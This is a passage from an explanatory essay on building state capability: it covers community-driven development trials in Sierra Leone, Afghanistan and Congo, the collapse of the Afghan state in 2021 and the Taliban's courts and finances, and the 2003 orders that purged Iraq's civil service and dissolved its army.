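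For a country that is improving, the calculation is simple:

years to strong capability = (6.5 − current score) / average gain per year

Bangladesh scored 3.26 and was gaining about 0.013 a year, so it would need roughly 250 years. (The published figure is 244, presumably from a less rounded rate.) Only three of the 13 weak countries that were improving would get there in less than 90 years.

Ratings don't go back far, but a country's age limits how fast it can have improved on average. Guatemala has been independent since 1839 and scored 3.43 in 2012. If it started at 2.5, about the lowest score at which a state can hold together, it gained 0.93 points in 173 years, or 0.0054 a year. At that rate it would reach 6.5 in 2584. Even at 0.032 a year, a pace that only a tenth of the countries exceeded, it would take until 2108.

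Andrews and colleagues say that these are not forecasts, and Liberia shows why. The same three researchers had written in *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews 2012) that Haiti or Liberia would take many decades to match India and millennia to match Singapore. By the 2016 calculation, Liberia was recovering so fast from civil war that it would reach 6.5 in 33 years, and India scored only 4.61. South Korea also shows the risk of projecting in a straight line. It was already above 6.5 in 2012, so if it started at 2.5 in 1948, it must have gained at least 0.06 points a year, about twice the pace in the optimistic scenario for Guatemala. The arithmetic is good evidence against three-year plans to build a capable state, but it cannot be used to predict when a particular country will succeed.

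### Rules that depend on other rules

Two rules are *complements* if each works better when the other is in place. After the wars in Liberia, Afghanistan and Sudan, international organisations working there soon demanded that governments award contracts by competitive bidding. Suppose that bidding saves money only if firms really compete, officials open the bids honestly, engineers inspect the work, and a court hears complaints. If each of these happens 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four happen about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If each happens only half the time, all four happen about 6% of the time.

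Suppose a donor improves only the courts, from 50% to 90%. In a country where the other three work 90% of the time, the success rate of bidding rises from 36% to 66%. In a country where they work half the time, it rises from 6% to 11%. The same court reform raises the success rate by about a sixth as much in the second country because the other three fail more often there.

The economist Gérard Roland argues in *Fast-Moving and Slow-Moving Institutions* that some of the four parts cannot change quickly, which makes it hard to import them all. Like North, Roland thinks that social norms change more slowly than formal rules, and he calls norms *slow-moving institutions*. He classes political institutions as *fast-moving* and places legal systems somewhere in between. A country that copies a foreign constitution therefore gets a fast-moving institution that developed alongside another society's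 slow-moving ones. Roland contrasts the settler colonies, where Europeans brought their own norms, with India, where British institutions arrived in a society with a deeply rooted caste system.

The settlers' other advantages weaken this comparison, as they did in the transplant study. India is also a problem for any explanation that relies heavily on national culture. Its Election Commission runs free and fair elections for the world's largest electorate, and its space agency put a craft into orbit around Mars in 2014. Yet studies of health workers in two states found absence rates of 40% to 70%. A space launch depends on a small number of engineers who can check each other's work, whereas a health service depends on thousands of people in scattered clinics, often with nobody watching. Norms probably matter more in the clinics, where supervision is less effective.

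### What planners cannot see

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott argued that governments see a society through maps, registers and averages, which leave out much of what local people know. He called this practical knowledge *mētis*, from a Greek word for cunning. People learn it by doing the work and often cannot write it down. Scott pointed out that workers can halt a factory just by following every rule, because production normally depends on shortcuts and improvisations that the rules leave out.

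Reformers can overlook institutions that already work. Andrews and colleagues take an example from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. The World Bank justified an irrigation project in Nepal in its loan documents on the ground that the valley had no irrigation. A delay gave surveyors time to look more closely, and they found 32 working irrigation schemes. These were missing from the government's records because farmers ran them.

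Studies of irrigation in Nepal found that schemes with modern dams and intakes delivered less water to farmers at the far end of the canal than the farmers' own schemes did. This may be because a simple dam of brush and stones needs constant repair, so farmers near the river need the labour of those at the far end and have to leave them some water in return. A concrete dam needs less repair, which would give the farmers near the river less reason to share.

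An engineer who copied a dam from a country with a strong irrigation authority would not have known that the dam it replaced was also sustaining a local agreement. But local arrangements can be unjust, and the people who run them may know exactly what a reform would do.

### Who loses from the reform

Sierra Leone has 149 paramount chiefs, all from hereditary ruling houses, who hold office for life. They have considerable control over land and labour and run the local courts outside the capital. Women cannot become chiefs in much of the country, and young men have little say. Historians list resentment of heavy-handed chiefs among the causes of the 1991–2002 civil war.

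A reform that gives women and young men a vote takes power from the chiefs. The chiefs are few, and each knows what he stands to lose. Those who would gain are many and poorly organised, and they may doubt that the new rules will last long enough to justify offending a chief. Chiefs can also resist without opposing the reform openly, by welcoming a new village committee and making sure it decides what they would have decided anyway.

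Officials can also keep an old arrangement going by ignoring instructions. In the Indian state of Rajasthan, researchers and a senior police officer agreed on several changes to how police stations worked, and planned to compare stations that adopted them with stations that did not. But stations ignored the orders to make some of the changes, including new duty schedules, and carried on just like the rest, which left no difference to study. The officers who ignored the schedules would have had to work them, but the result does not show whether that was their reason.

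### GoBifo: 236 villages in Sierra Leone

After the war, Sierra Leone's government and the World Bank tried to make village government more inclusive through a programme called GoBifo ("move forward" in Krio). Casey, Glennerster and Miguel, in *Reshaping Institutions* (2012), tested it by randomly choosing half of 236 villages to take part. Between 2005 and 2009, each participating village received $4,667, or about $100 per household, for projects such as latrines, drying floors for grain and small-business training. Each also set up a development committee that had to include women and young adults, and one of the three signatories to the village bank account had to be a woman. Facilitators gave each village about six months of in-person help over three and a half years. The programme spent about as much on training and oversight as on the grants.

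The researchers measured nearly 200 outcomes, so some were bound to look impressive by chance. They therefore fixed their list of outcomes and statistical tests before they analysed the final data. They later showed that without this precaution they could have drawn either of two opposite, wrong conclusions about the programme's effect on institutions.

In 2016, eleven years after the launch, a team returned to all 236 villages. *Long-Run Effects of Aid* (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2023) compares the two rounds. The table shows the gap between GoBifo villages and the others in standard deviations. For a single measure with a bell-shaped distribution, an effect of 0.3 would move a village from the middle of the ranking to about the 62nd percentile, and an effect of 0.03 would move it to about the 51st.

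| Outcome | Effect in 2009 | Effect in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| **Infrastructure and economy, overall** | 0.298 | 0.204 |
| Local public goods | 0.204 | 0.228 |
| Economic welfare | 0.376 | 0.240 |
| **Institutions, overall** | 0.028 | 0.066 |
| Inclusion of women, young adults and the poor | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| Roles of chiefs and elected local government | 0.056 | −0.050 |
| Trust | 0.042 | 0.107 |

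The public goods lasted until at least 2016, when GoBifo villages had an average of 3.5 of 12 basic facilities in working order, compared with 2.5 in the other villages. In 2009, the effect on institutions was too small to distinguish from zero. Women in GoBifo villages were no more likely than women elsewhere to attend a community meeting or speak at one, and chiefs had as much control over the new committees as chiefs in other villages had over similar bodies.

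By 2016 the overall effect on institutions was statistically clear but still small, and part of it came from the survival of the committees themselves. This does not show that institutions were slowly improving, because on the questions asked the same way both times, the effect was 0.086 in 2009 and 0.065 in 2016.

The committees also provide the test of mimicry described earlier. In 2009 about 86% of GoBifo villages had a committee, compared with 46% of the others. By 2016, after most of the money and attention had gone, the figures were about 60% and 43%. Some committees lasted, but they seem to have done little that was new. In 2016 the researchers told every village about a competition for grants of $2,500, asked it to choose people to write a proposal, and watched how it did so. GoBifo made no detectable difference to how villages behaved overall, to the quality of their proposals or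 to their chances of winning.

Before analysing the 2016 data, the researchers asked 126 experts to predict the results. Policymakers in Sierra Leone expected the effect on institutions to be around 0.25, almost four times the actual effect. Eleven of the 23 academics predicted exactly zero, which was too low.

### Afghanistan and eastern Congo

The National Solidarity Programme, Afghanistan's largest development programme, had more money per village. Each village elected a council by secret ballot, with equal numbers of seats for men and women, and received an average of $33,000 for projects. In *The National Solidarity Programme*, Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2015) followed 500 villages in ten districts. A lottery selected 250 of them to receive the programme in 2007, and the rest waited until after the final survey in 2011.

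By 2011 the programme had raised the use of protected water sources by 15% and electricity use by 26%. More girls were attending school. The irrigation projects made no difference to whether farmers had enough water, and household incomes did not rise.

The political results were more mixed than in Sierra Leone. Villagers became more accepting of elections and of women's participation, and these changes lasted. But the councils did little to change who actually led the village, and people in villages with councils rated local governance worse. Villagers' opinion of the national government improved during the projects, then mostly fell back after they were complete. The programme's managers dispute the findings on local governance.

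Another experiment in the same villages suggests that the problem may have been an unclear division of work between the new councils and the customary leaders. *Do Elected Councils Improve Governance?* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2013) studied how villages distributed aid. Where an elected council was in charge of the distribution, more of the aid reached the people it was meant for. Where nobody had made clear whether the council or the customary leaders were in charge, having a council led to more embezzlement.

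The Tuungane programme worked in 1,250 war-affected villages in eastern Congo, with about 1.78 million people, between 2007 and 2011. Villagers elected committees that had to include women, received training in good governance, and chose and oversaw local projects. *Exporting democratic practices* (Humphreys, Sánchez de la Sierra and Van der Windt, 2019) reports a test of whether this had changed how villages handled money. The researchers gave 457 villages $1,000 each in cash, with no conditions. A lottery had decided which of these villages took part in Tuungane. The researchers then recorded how each village decided what to do with the money and whether local leaders took it for themselves.

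They found no evidence that Tuungane had changed either. This was a demanding test because it measured what people did after the programme's rules no longer applied. A follow-up eight years after the launch found that some of the buildings had lasted, but it detected no effect on public services, incomes, inclusion or local institutions.

Reviews of such programmes reach similar conclusions. A 2018 meta-analysis by Katherine Casey found that they deliver local infrastructure but have little visible effect on institutions, at least in the short run. The political scientists Elisabeth King and Cyrus Samii compared four trials in countries affected by conflict and concluded that the programmes had generally not produced lasting gains in cooperation that carried over to other activities.

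### What the trials leave open

The programmes were small compared with what they were trying to change. A hundred dollars per household and a weekly visit from a facilitator is not much against the power of a chief who controls the land. King and Samii suggest that low intensity and early measurement may explain some of the disappointing results. The long follow-up in Sierra Leone partly addresses the concern about early measurement, but it covers only one programme, which kept some staff and gave further grants to about half of its villages after 2009.

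All the villages in each trial were also under the same national state, and no village committee could reform the police or the national courts. Sierra Leone brought back elected district councils in the same period, but they covered both groups of villages, so the experiment cannot measure their effect. The results also may not carry over to wartime conditions, since fighting forced the Afghan trial to leave out southern provinces such as Helmand and Kandahar.

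Outsiders' rules can sometimes change who decides. Casey and colleagues contrast GoBifo with India, where the law reserves some leadership posts on village councils for women. Studies found that these quotas shifted public spending towards things women wanted and reduced prejudice against female candidates. Indian village councils are part of the state and control substantial budgets, whereas GoBifo encouraged villages to include women without directly challenging the people in charge. That could explain why the Indian rule worked, though the two countries differ in many other ways.

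### Does local trial and error work better?

Andrews and colleagues think reformers should start with problems rather than imported solutions. In their approach, *problem-driven iterative adaptation*, local people first choose a problem that matters to them, such as medicines that never reach the clinics. Officials get permission to depart from the usual rules, then try something small, see what happens and adjust. What works spreads through contacts between organisations. Andrews and colleagues think an agency becomes capable by trying to solve problems and learning from its failures.

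Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews also warn against asking too much of a new system too soon, which they call *premature load bearing*. In *Looking Like a State* (2013), they argue that unrealistic expectations undercut local learning and the political support that a reform needs.

Countries with good public services organise them in very different ways. The Dutch state, for instance, pays for pupils to attend a school of their choice instead of running one centralised system, and its pupils get some of the best results among rich countries. This variety is a good argument against insisting on a single model, but it does not show how a weak state can develop a model of its own.

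Roland cites China as a success for gradual experimentation. Several provinces tried breaking up collective farms before the policy spread nationwide, and the government later tested market reforms in special economic zones. The economy grew by more than 8% a year for two decades. But China's state capability fell slightly between 1996 and 2012 on the index that Andrews and colleagues use. So China is better evidence that experiments can find policies that make a country richer than evidence that they make its officials more capable.

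Andrews and colleagues report that people have managed to use their method in Afghanistan, Sierra Leone and Tajikistan, and they caution that it does not guarantee success. Using it in such difficult places is an achievement, but it doesn't show that the method works better than copying. Showing that would require comparing the results of similar agencies, some that experiment and some that import a ready-made reform, using the same measure. Local experiments can also fail to last. In India, promising reforms often depend on one determined civil servant and disappear when that person leaves.

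GoBifo provides some indirect evidence for local choice. Villagers picked the projects, while the programme decided who had to sit on the committee, and the projects lasted better than the committees. Casey and colleagues note that nearly half the wells a European donor drilled in Kenya in the 1980s had stopped working within a decade, whereas GoBifo's advantage in public goods had not measurably shrunk. They think villagers may have looked after the GoBifo facilities because they had wanted them. But maintaining a concrete drying floor also takes much less effort each year than keeping up a new way of running meetings.

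## Why did the state built in Afghanistan collapse in 2021?

The village councils of the National Solidarity Programme were one small part of an attempt to build a state. In 2001 the United States and its allies drove out the Taliban, an Islamist movement that had taken Kabul five years earlier. They then spent two decades helping to create an elected government, a national army and a system of courts. By mid-2021 the US Congress had appropriated $144.7 billion for the work, including nearly $90 billion for the army and police. Adjusted for inflation, that is far more than the United States spent on the Marshall Plan, its programme to rebuild western Europe after the Second World War. On 6 August 2021 the Taliban captured their first provincial capital, apparently without a fight. Nine days later President Ashraf Ghani fled by helicopter and his government collapsed.

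The most comprehensive official account of the failure is the *Final Report* (2025) of the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), an agency that Congress created in 2008 to audit reconstruction spending. SIGAR's staff knew the American side of the project very well. But most of the people the report quotes on whether the project could have worked are former American officials, some of whom had helped to run it. Research on what Afghans did, and why, supports much of SIGAR's account and contradicts part of it.

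### Services first, then legitimacy

Aid agencies call the chain of effects they expect from a programme its *theory of change*. As SIGAR reconstructs it, the theory in Afghanistan was that the government, with foreign help, would restore security, improve the courts, provide roads, schools and clinics, and revive the economy. Afghans would then see the government as capable and legitimate and stop supporting the Taliban. The insurgency would fail, and al-Qaeda would have no refuge to return to.

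Even if the services arrived, people might welcome a clinic without giving the government lasting credit for it, as happened in the village council experiment. The starting point was also very low. In 1999 fewer than a third of Afghan children were in school, and in 2001 nearly two-thirds of adults could not read. President George W. Bush called for a new Marshall Plan, but the original had helped countries that already had modern economies, while much of what the Americans wanted to build in Afghanistan had never existed there.

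Pressure to show progress made matters worse. In 2009 the US military began to treat money as a "weapons system". Superiors often judged commanders by how much they had spent on local projects and gave too little attention to what the projects achieved.

### An army that could not fight alone

The United States modelled the Afghan forces on its own military, whose ground troops rely on aircraft to strike the enemy, fly out the wounded and bring in supplies, and on experienced sergeants to lead small units. Afghanistan's army had no tradition of such non-commissioned officers. According to SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), the United States supplied more than 600,000 weapons, 80,000 vehicles and 300 aircraft, but officials projected that the Afghan air force could not support itself before 2030.

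The Americans also needed battlefield success before they could bring their soldiers home, and their soldiers were much better at fighting than Afghan soldiers. So they often led the missions themselves, or supplied the air strikes, transport and intelligence, and Afghan units got less practice. During the handover of security to Afghan forces, the highest grade the Americans could give an Afghan unit was "independent with advisors".

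In 2020 the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban in Doha that set the terms for an American withdrawal. The previous year American aircraft had carried out 7,423 strikes, the most since at least 2009, and senior Afghan officials told SIGAR that their forces had been retaking territory. After the agreement the United States limited its strikes. In May 2021 it withdrew the contractors who maintained Afghan aircraft, so fewer aircraft could fly. The army could not move supplies quickly enough by road, and units complained of shortages of ammunition, food and water. Ghani kept replacing commanders with loyalists.

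The agreement also destroyed morale. Afghan soldiers had counted on the Americans to prevent heavy losses and to make their own government pay them. The speed of the collapse makes more sense if each soldier's choice depended on what he expected other soldiers to do, like that of the traders choosing between the court and the elders. Suppose that holding a post is worth 3 to a soldier if the neighbouring posts hold too, and −10 if they give up and leave him surrounded. Surrendering on agreed terms is worth 0. If q is the chance that the neighbours hold, he fights only when

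3q − 10(1 − q) > 0, that is, when q > 10/13, or about 77%.

Now suppose air support reduces the loss from 10 to 4, because aircraft can cover a retreat. The soldier then fights whenever q is above 4/7, or about 57%. If he thinks his neighbours are 65% likely to hold, he will fight with air support and surrender without it. Each surrender lowers q at the next post.

These numbers are invented, but the pattern resembles what happened. By July 2021 the Taliban controlled about half of Afghanistan's districts, many of which had given up without resistance. Taliban commanders negotiated surrenders one district at a time, and news of each surrender reached the next district almost immediately.

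Nobody knew how many soldiers and police Afghanistan had. In July President Joe Biden said that it had 300,000 well-equipped troops against something like 75,000 Taliban, but SIGAR had warned about *ghosts*, invented soldiers and police whose salaries corrupt officers kept. The payroll system listed 111,850 police on 24 June. On 14 August, the day before Kabul fell, it listed 112,924, with 93.5% of them present for duty, even though the Taliban had overrun most of the country in the seven weeks between.

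Khalid Payenda, a former acting finance minister, estimated that the army and police together actually had 40,000 to 50,000 members at most. No reliable count exists to check his estimate. If he was right and Biden's figure for the Taliban was roughly correct, the government's forces were outnumbered.

### A government that donors paid for

In 2020 the Afghan government raised $2.28 billion itself, which covered about a fifth of public spending, and received about $8.6 billion from donors. A government in this position has more reason to satisfy its donors than its taxpayers, and it cannot keep its army if the donors leave.

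Foreign spending supported the wider economy too. Income per head rose from $117 in 2001 to a peak of $669 in 2012, but SIGAR attributes the rise to foreign money that could not last. By 2021 a third of the population faced crisis or emergency levels of food insecurity.

Kabul Bank, the country's largest private bank, handled the salaries of soldiers and police. Its chairman, Sherkhan Farnood, admitted that it was a pyramid scheme. The bank lent its customers' deposits to fictitious companies for the benefit of well-connected shareholders, who never repaid the loans. It hid the losses by using American money meant for salaries to pay customers who withdrew their savings. When the bank nearly collapsed in 2010, about $982 million was missing. The main beneficiaries included a brother of the president and a brother of the vice-president.

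### Strongmen and disputed elections

The Americans needed allies against the Taliban quickly, and the men who could offer fighters were often warlords with a record of atrocities. One ally, Gul Agha Sherzai, the governor of Kandahar, told foreign troops that people he wanted to get rid of were Taliban. According to the British general Nick Carter, the troops believed him and attacked those people, which drove others to join the insurgency.

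Abdul Raziq, a police commander in Kandahar, faced widespread accusations of torture and murder while the United States trained, armed and paid his men. The American general Dan Bolger said there was "absolute security" wherever Raziq was in charge, because Raziq killed anyone who crossed him. So the strongmen did sometimes provide security, but this kind of security gave people little reason to think the government legitimate.

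Political connections also protected men from the law. In July 2010 the authorities arrested Mohammad Zia Salehi, an aide to President Hamid Karzai, after a wiretap recorded him asking for a bribe to obstruct an investigation into a money-transfer firm. Karzai ordered his release within hours. The *New York Times* reported that the CIA was paying Salehi. If so, one American agency was funding a man whom others were building a case against. His release gave Afghan police and prosecutors reason to think that arresting well-connected suspects was not worth the effort.

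Elections did not settle who should govern. After the disputed vote of 2014, US Secretary of State John Kerry brokered a deal under which Ghani became president and his rival, Abdullah Abdullah, became chief executive, a post with no basis in the constitution. The two men stood again in 2019. About 10% of eligible voters took part, the electoral commission took five months to declare Ghani the winner, and on 9 March 2020 the two men held rival inaugurations in Kabul.

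Voting was dangerous, so the low turnout is not a reliable measure of what Afghans thought of their government. The two inaugurations are better evidence of its weakness. The 2014 deal had given Abdullah reason to expect more from holding out until the Americans intervened than from accepting the result.

### Why people took disputes to the Taliban

By 2015, Western countries had also spent about $1 billion on the Afghan government's justice system, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Taliban justice system appeals to Afghans*. The article quotes a Kandahar man who had taken a land dispute to Taliban judges across the border in Pakistan, where he found hundreds of people waiting.

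SIGAR blames the design of the state courts. They were slow and corrupt, and they had little in common with the village councils that Afghans were used to. American officials had been wary of supporting those councils for fear of endorsing decisions that violated human rights, but the formal courts also violated human rights. A woman who fled a violent home could be charged with sex outside marriage, and Human Rights Watch estimated in 2013 that half of the women in Afghan prisons had been arrested for "moral crimes".

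The political scientist Adam Baczko, who did fieldwork on justice during the war, argues instead that Afghans had too many authorities to choose from (*How the Taliban Justice System Contributed to their Victory in Afghanistan*, Social Science Research Council). Decades of war had left many property disputes and contradictory rulings. Foreign donors added laws that conflicted with existing ones, and foreign armies set up "traditional" councils of their own. In 2010 a UN official in Paktya province counted four kinds of council there, organised by the US aid agency, American special forces, the provincial governor and the central government. A family that lost its case before one council could take it to another.

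The Taliban's courts looked more like those of a state than a return to custom. The Taliban appointed judges, moved them between districts to keep them out of local interests, monitored their work and allowed appeals. *Rebel rule of law*, a research paper based on dozens of interviews, finds that these courts displaced customary dispute settlement as well as the government's courts. This is hard to reconcile with the view, common among American officers, that Afghans naturally reject central authority.

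The system was also cheap, because the Taliban did not have to train judges or write a legal code. The judges came from religious schools in Afghanistan and Pakistan that belonged to the Deobandi movement, an Islamic revival that began in nineteenth-century India, and they had already spent about ten years studying the same body of Islamic law. Much of this training was as foreign in origin as the government's statutes, but villagers knew the basic principles and respected the scholars who taught them. This kind of familiarity was also associated with better results in the cross-country data on legal transplants.

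Taliban judges worked without courthouses to avoid air strikes, and often travelled to a village after a single phone call. *Courting Civilians During Conflict* (Grasse, Sexton and Wright, 2024) gives three reasons why people used the courts: they had religious authority, were easy to reach, and could enforce their rulings. In Ghaziabad district, two families had quarrelled for years over a forest. They went to arbitration, but the loser ignored the decision and went unpunished. Taliban judges then ruled on the case and threatened arson if either family broke the judgment. The quarrel ended, and even villagers with little sympathy for the Taliban approved.

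Grasse and colleagues also tried to measure how Taliban courts affected the insurgency. They compared districts where the courts operated between 2011 and 2013 with districts that never had one, giving more weight to those whose earlier trends were similar. In NATO-commissioned surveys, people's willingness to take a dispute to a state court fell by 15% after the courts arrived, and support for the Taliban's return to power rose by 23%. Violent disputes between civilians became less common, but the Taliban carried out more attacks and intimidated civilians more.

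The Taliban decided where to send judges and may have picked places where support for them was already growing. Matching on past trends can reduce this bias but not rule it out. Some people may also have given the survey the answers they thought safest, though Grasse and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole change. Baczko is also cautious about how much the courts contributed to the Taliban's victory. The order the courts enforced was harsh, especially for women, whom the judges left under the authority of male heads of household, even when those men used violence.

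### Could it have worked?

Some former officials trace the failure to the conference in Bonn in late 2001, which planned the new government without the Taliban. Douglas Lute, a former deputy national security adviser, told SIGAR that leaving them out had lit a slow fuse. The Taliban still had support in parts of the country but no lawful way to use it. Ronald Neumann, a former ambassador to Kabul, replies that in 2002 the war looked won and nobody could have been expected to foresee the Taliban's recovery. Even if that excuses the people who made the decision, the decision may still have done harm.

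The Iraq war is another popular explanation. James Dobbins, a former special envoy, spoke of years of "calculated neglect" while the United States sent its resources to Iraq. Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research group, thinks Afghans probably suffered less because the American presence stayed fairly small. Jacqueline Hazelton, formerly a professor at the US Naval War College, argues that extra resources would have paid for more of the same mistakes. The events in Kandahar support Clark and Hazelton, since Sherzai could not have used foreign troops against his enemies if the troops had not been there.

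Views differ most sharply on the withdrawal. James Mattis, a former secretary of defense, wanted to reduce troop numbers gradually over a generation. Andrew Natsios, who once ran the US aid agency, thought a small force could have stayed indefinitely, as in South Korea. Several interviewees said the Doha agreement, which the Americans negotiated without the Afghan government, weakened that government and encouraged the Taliban.

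Carter Malkasian, a historian of the war who advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sees very little evidence that Afghan forces would have succeeded had the Americans stayed, and says the Taliban would never have accepted an extended occupation. Michael McKinley, another former ambassador, objects that describing the later war as low-casualty ignores Afghan casualties. John Tierney, a former congressman, thought success would have taken about a million troops and outright colonisation.

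A small force with aircraft might well have kept Ghani in Kabul for several more years, as the Afghan advances of 2019 suggest. But those advances depended on American air power, and the Taliban held more territory late in the war than at any earlier point in it. SIGAR separates the immediate causes of the collapse, such as the withdrawal and Ghani's changes of command, from older ones, such as corruption and poorly trained advisers. The immediate causes explain why the state fell in August 2021, but not why it was still so fragile after twenty years.

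It is harder to say whether a different plan would have worked. Most of the former officials who call the failure inevitable said so afterwards, and they disagree about when it became unavoidable. McKinley recalls that a minority of officials were discussing a possible collapse five years in advance. There is strong evidence that the plan the Americans followed could not produce a self-sufficient state in twenty years, but much less evidence about plans that nobody tried, such as a settlement with the Taliban in 2002 or a government without the strongmen.

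### What the Taliban kept

The Taliban took over a much larger administration than the one they had run in the 1990s. *What Do the Taleban Spend Afghanistan's Money On?* (Clark and Shapour, 2023), a study for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, found that the bureaucracy had "remained intact". The government's accounting software and its systems for issuing passports and identity cards were still in use. Thousands of civil servants fled, but the vast majority returned to work under Taliban appointees, according to the United States Institute of Peace. They needed their salaries. The Taliban had plenty of experience collecting taxes but little running public services, so they needed the staff.

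The change is clearest in customs. The table compares the last normal year of the old government, the Islamic Republic, with the Taliban's first full year, in billions of afghanis. The 2022 figures are projected from nine months of data.

| Revenue | 2019 (Republic) | 2022 (Taliban) |
|---|---|---|
| Customs | 37 | 97 |
| Other domestic revenue | about 170 | about 84 |
| Foreign grants | 189 | 0 |
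| **Total** | **396** | **181** |

After the Taliban took over, customs revenue was more than two and a half times as high as under the Republic, although the economy had crashed. Domestic revenue as a whole fell by only about an eighth. Clark and Shapour explain that under the Republic much of the money had gone into officials' pockets or to insurgents as protection payments. The Taliban adopted the finance ministry's existing systems and largely kept its procedures, but they quickly replaced the senior officials at the border crossings. Officials now had more reason to hand over what they collected. The Taliban's victory also helped directly, because traders no longer had to pay insurgents as well as the government.

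Revenue has continued to grow. The World Bank's *Afghanistan's economy shows resilience but living standards are falling* (2026) reports that it reached 19.8% of national income in 2025 and credits stricter tax enforcement. Xinhua's *Afghanistan's economy projected to grow 3 pct in 2026, World Bank says* (2026), citing the Bank's latest update, reports that revenue rose another 10.2% in the first half of 2026 even though customs duties fell.

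None of this means that the Taliban govern well. Income per head fell by 5.6% in 2025, mainly because about 3.7 million Afghans had returned from abroad. According to World Bank figures in Central Chronicle's *Taliban administration spent $1.49 bn on security in 2025*, the government spent 96.9 billion afghanis on security in the first nine months of the 2025 fiscal year, nearly half of its budget, and 15.7 billion on development. Clark's *The End of US Aid to Afghanistan* describes how health care, which depends heavily on foreign aid, has suffered from the American cuts. Malay Mail (2025) reported that the finance ministry was still paying civil servants two months of overdue salary in June 2025.

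The Taliban are also secretive about money. The Republic's last budgets were typically about 275 pages long, while the Taliban's first was a five-page spreadsheet with a 25-page explanation. The finance ministry's figures leave out the religious taxes the Taliban collect on harvests and livestock. Clark and Shapour therefore think the Taliban have not yet earned their reputation for honesty.

Control over revenue still causes conflict within the Taliban. In July 2026 they detained a powerful commander in Badakhshan, a mineral-rich province, and released him only after he publicly pledged loyalty. The Lowy Institute's *The Taliban's harder task to turn conquest into control* reports that the dispute came close to armed conflict.

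The Taliban kept far less of the parts of the state that made rules or used force. They set aside the 2004 constitution and have issued more than 260 decrees, according to *Five years on* (Gul, 2026). They dismissed nearly all the Republic's judges and closed the special units that prosecuted violence against women. Many women in other government jobs had to stay at home, though some still drew a salary for signing an attendance sheet.

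The Taliban use the vehicles and aircraft that the United States gave the Republic's army, but they mostly replaced its soldiers. They took back pilots, engineers, doctors and other specialists, often at a lower rank. Of the 44,942 people in what the interior ministry called military posts in 2022, only 2,716, or about 6%, had served the Republic. The Taliban used the Republic's biometric records to find out who had served it. One man told Clark and Shapour that he had only ever been a day labourer at a military camp, but his name was in the database, and the Taliban would not employ him.

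## What happened in Iraq when existing institutions were dismantled?

The Americans had little to build on in Afghanistan, but in Iraq, which they invaded in March 2003, they found ministries, a large civil service and a conscript army, which they planned to use. American advisers would replace each minister and a few senior officials, and everyone else would keep working. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser at the time, later said the assumption was that "the institutions would hold, everything from ministries to police forces". Within about six weeks of the fall of Baghdad, the occupiers had purged the top of the civil service and abolished the army.

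The fullest account of these decisions is *Occupying Iraq* (Dobbins and colleagues, 2009), a history from the research organisation RAND. James Dobbins is the former envoy who accused Washington of neglecting Afghanistan. He and his colleagues had access to nearly 100,000 internal documents and interviewed many of the people in charge, so they tell the story largely as Americans in Baghdad saw it.

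The Iraqi state was in worse condition than the planners knew. During the 1990s its annual health spending had fallen from the equivalent of $17 per person to about 50 cents. After Baghdad fell on 9 April, looting and fires destroyed 17 of the 20 ministry buildings that the Americans meant to reopen. Most of the ministries' senior officials disappeared. By mid-May, when the purge had barely begun, no ministry was working at more than 40% of its capacity.

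### Two orders in eight days

L. Paul Bremer, a former ambassador, arrived on 12 May to govern Iraq as head of the Coalition Provisional Authority. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, his first formal act was Order 1, which removed senior members of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party from public jobs. In the order's preamble, the Coalition Provisional Authority (2003) cited Iraqis' fear of Baathist officials and the danger to its own soldiers. Order 2 dissolved the army, the defence ministry and the intelligence service.

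| | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Date** | 16 May 2003 | 23 May 2003 |
| **Who lost their posts** | The party's top four ranks, and any full member in the top three layers of management of a state body | All members of the armed forces and the intelligence service |
| **How many** | 20,000 (the Authority's estimate) to 50,000 (its critics') | About 230,000 officers and sergeants, plus conscripts |
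| **Later retreat** | Bremer rehired several thousand teachers | Stipends from July 2003, and nearly 100,000 officers and sergeants recruited by the end of 2008 under a programme for Saddam-era personnel |

Both of Bremer's orders began as other people's ideas. Iraqi exiles working with the State Department had proposed the purge, and officials briefed President Bush on a version of it in March. Walter Slocombe, a former senior defense official whom the Pentagon had chosen to oversee security in Iraq, drafted the order on the army. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, approved it on 19 May. When Bremer told the National Security Council about it three days later, nobody objected, although some officers assumed he would soon recall much of the old army. Jay Garner, the retired general whom Bremer was replacing, argued against both orders.

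By contrast, Pfiffner (2010) concludes in *US Blunders in Iraq* that the orders reversed earlier decisions of the Council over the objections of senior military and intelligence officers, and that Vice President Dick Cheney most likely made the choice. Pfiffner infers Cheney's role, whereas Dobbins and colleagues document each step through the Pentagon. But a record of who signed a document does not establish who wanted the decision made, and both accounts trace the decisions to Washington.

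### Had the army already gone?

Bremer and Slocombe have always replied that they had no army left to dissolve. Jonathon Riley, a British general who helped train the new army, also told the Iraq Inquiry that the old one "had disbanded itself". The soldiers had gone home, as the American military had urged them to, and looters had stripped the barracks of wiring, plumbing and even bricks. Many of the conscripts were Shia who had served under mostly Sunni officers, and Slocombe argued that they would not return unless the Americans went house to house and forced them. The old army also had some 11,000 generals (apparently counting colonels and men who had effectively retired), so a new force would have had to turn most of them away.

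Defenders of the order disbanding the Iraqi army were right that its barracks were ruined and its units had dissolved. But an American colonel, Paul Hughes, had been meeting Iraqi officers who had registered 137,000 former soldiers for a promised payment of $20, and he believed that most of the army would answer a recall. The registrations suggest that the officers could still find their men, though they don't prove that the men would have returned to duty. If institutions depend on what people expect of one another, then part of the army still existed in May 2003 in its ranks, its lists of names and the soldiers' hope of being paid again, until the order ended that hope.

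It also did not clearly provide for the soldiers' pay. In June Bremer warned Rumsfeld that the unemployed officers and sergeants, some of whom were demonstrating, were a significant threat. The demonstrations stopped as soon as the Authority announced monthly stipends. By then insurgents were offering young men $100 to kill an American soldier, and nobody knows how many former soldiers accepted. Dobbins and colleagues think the Authority should have placed the whole army on inactive status, kept paying it and recalled people selectively.

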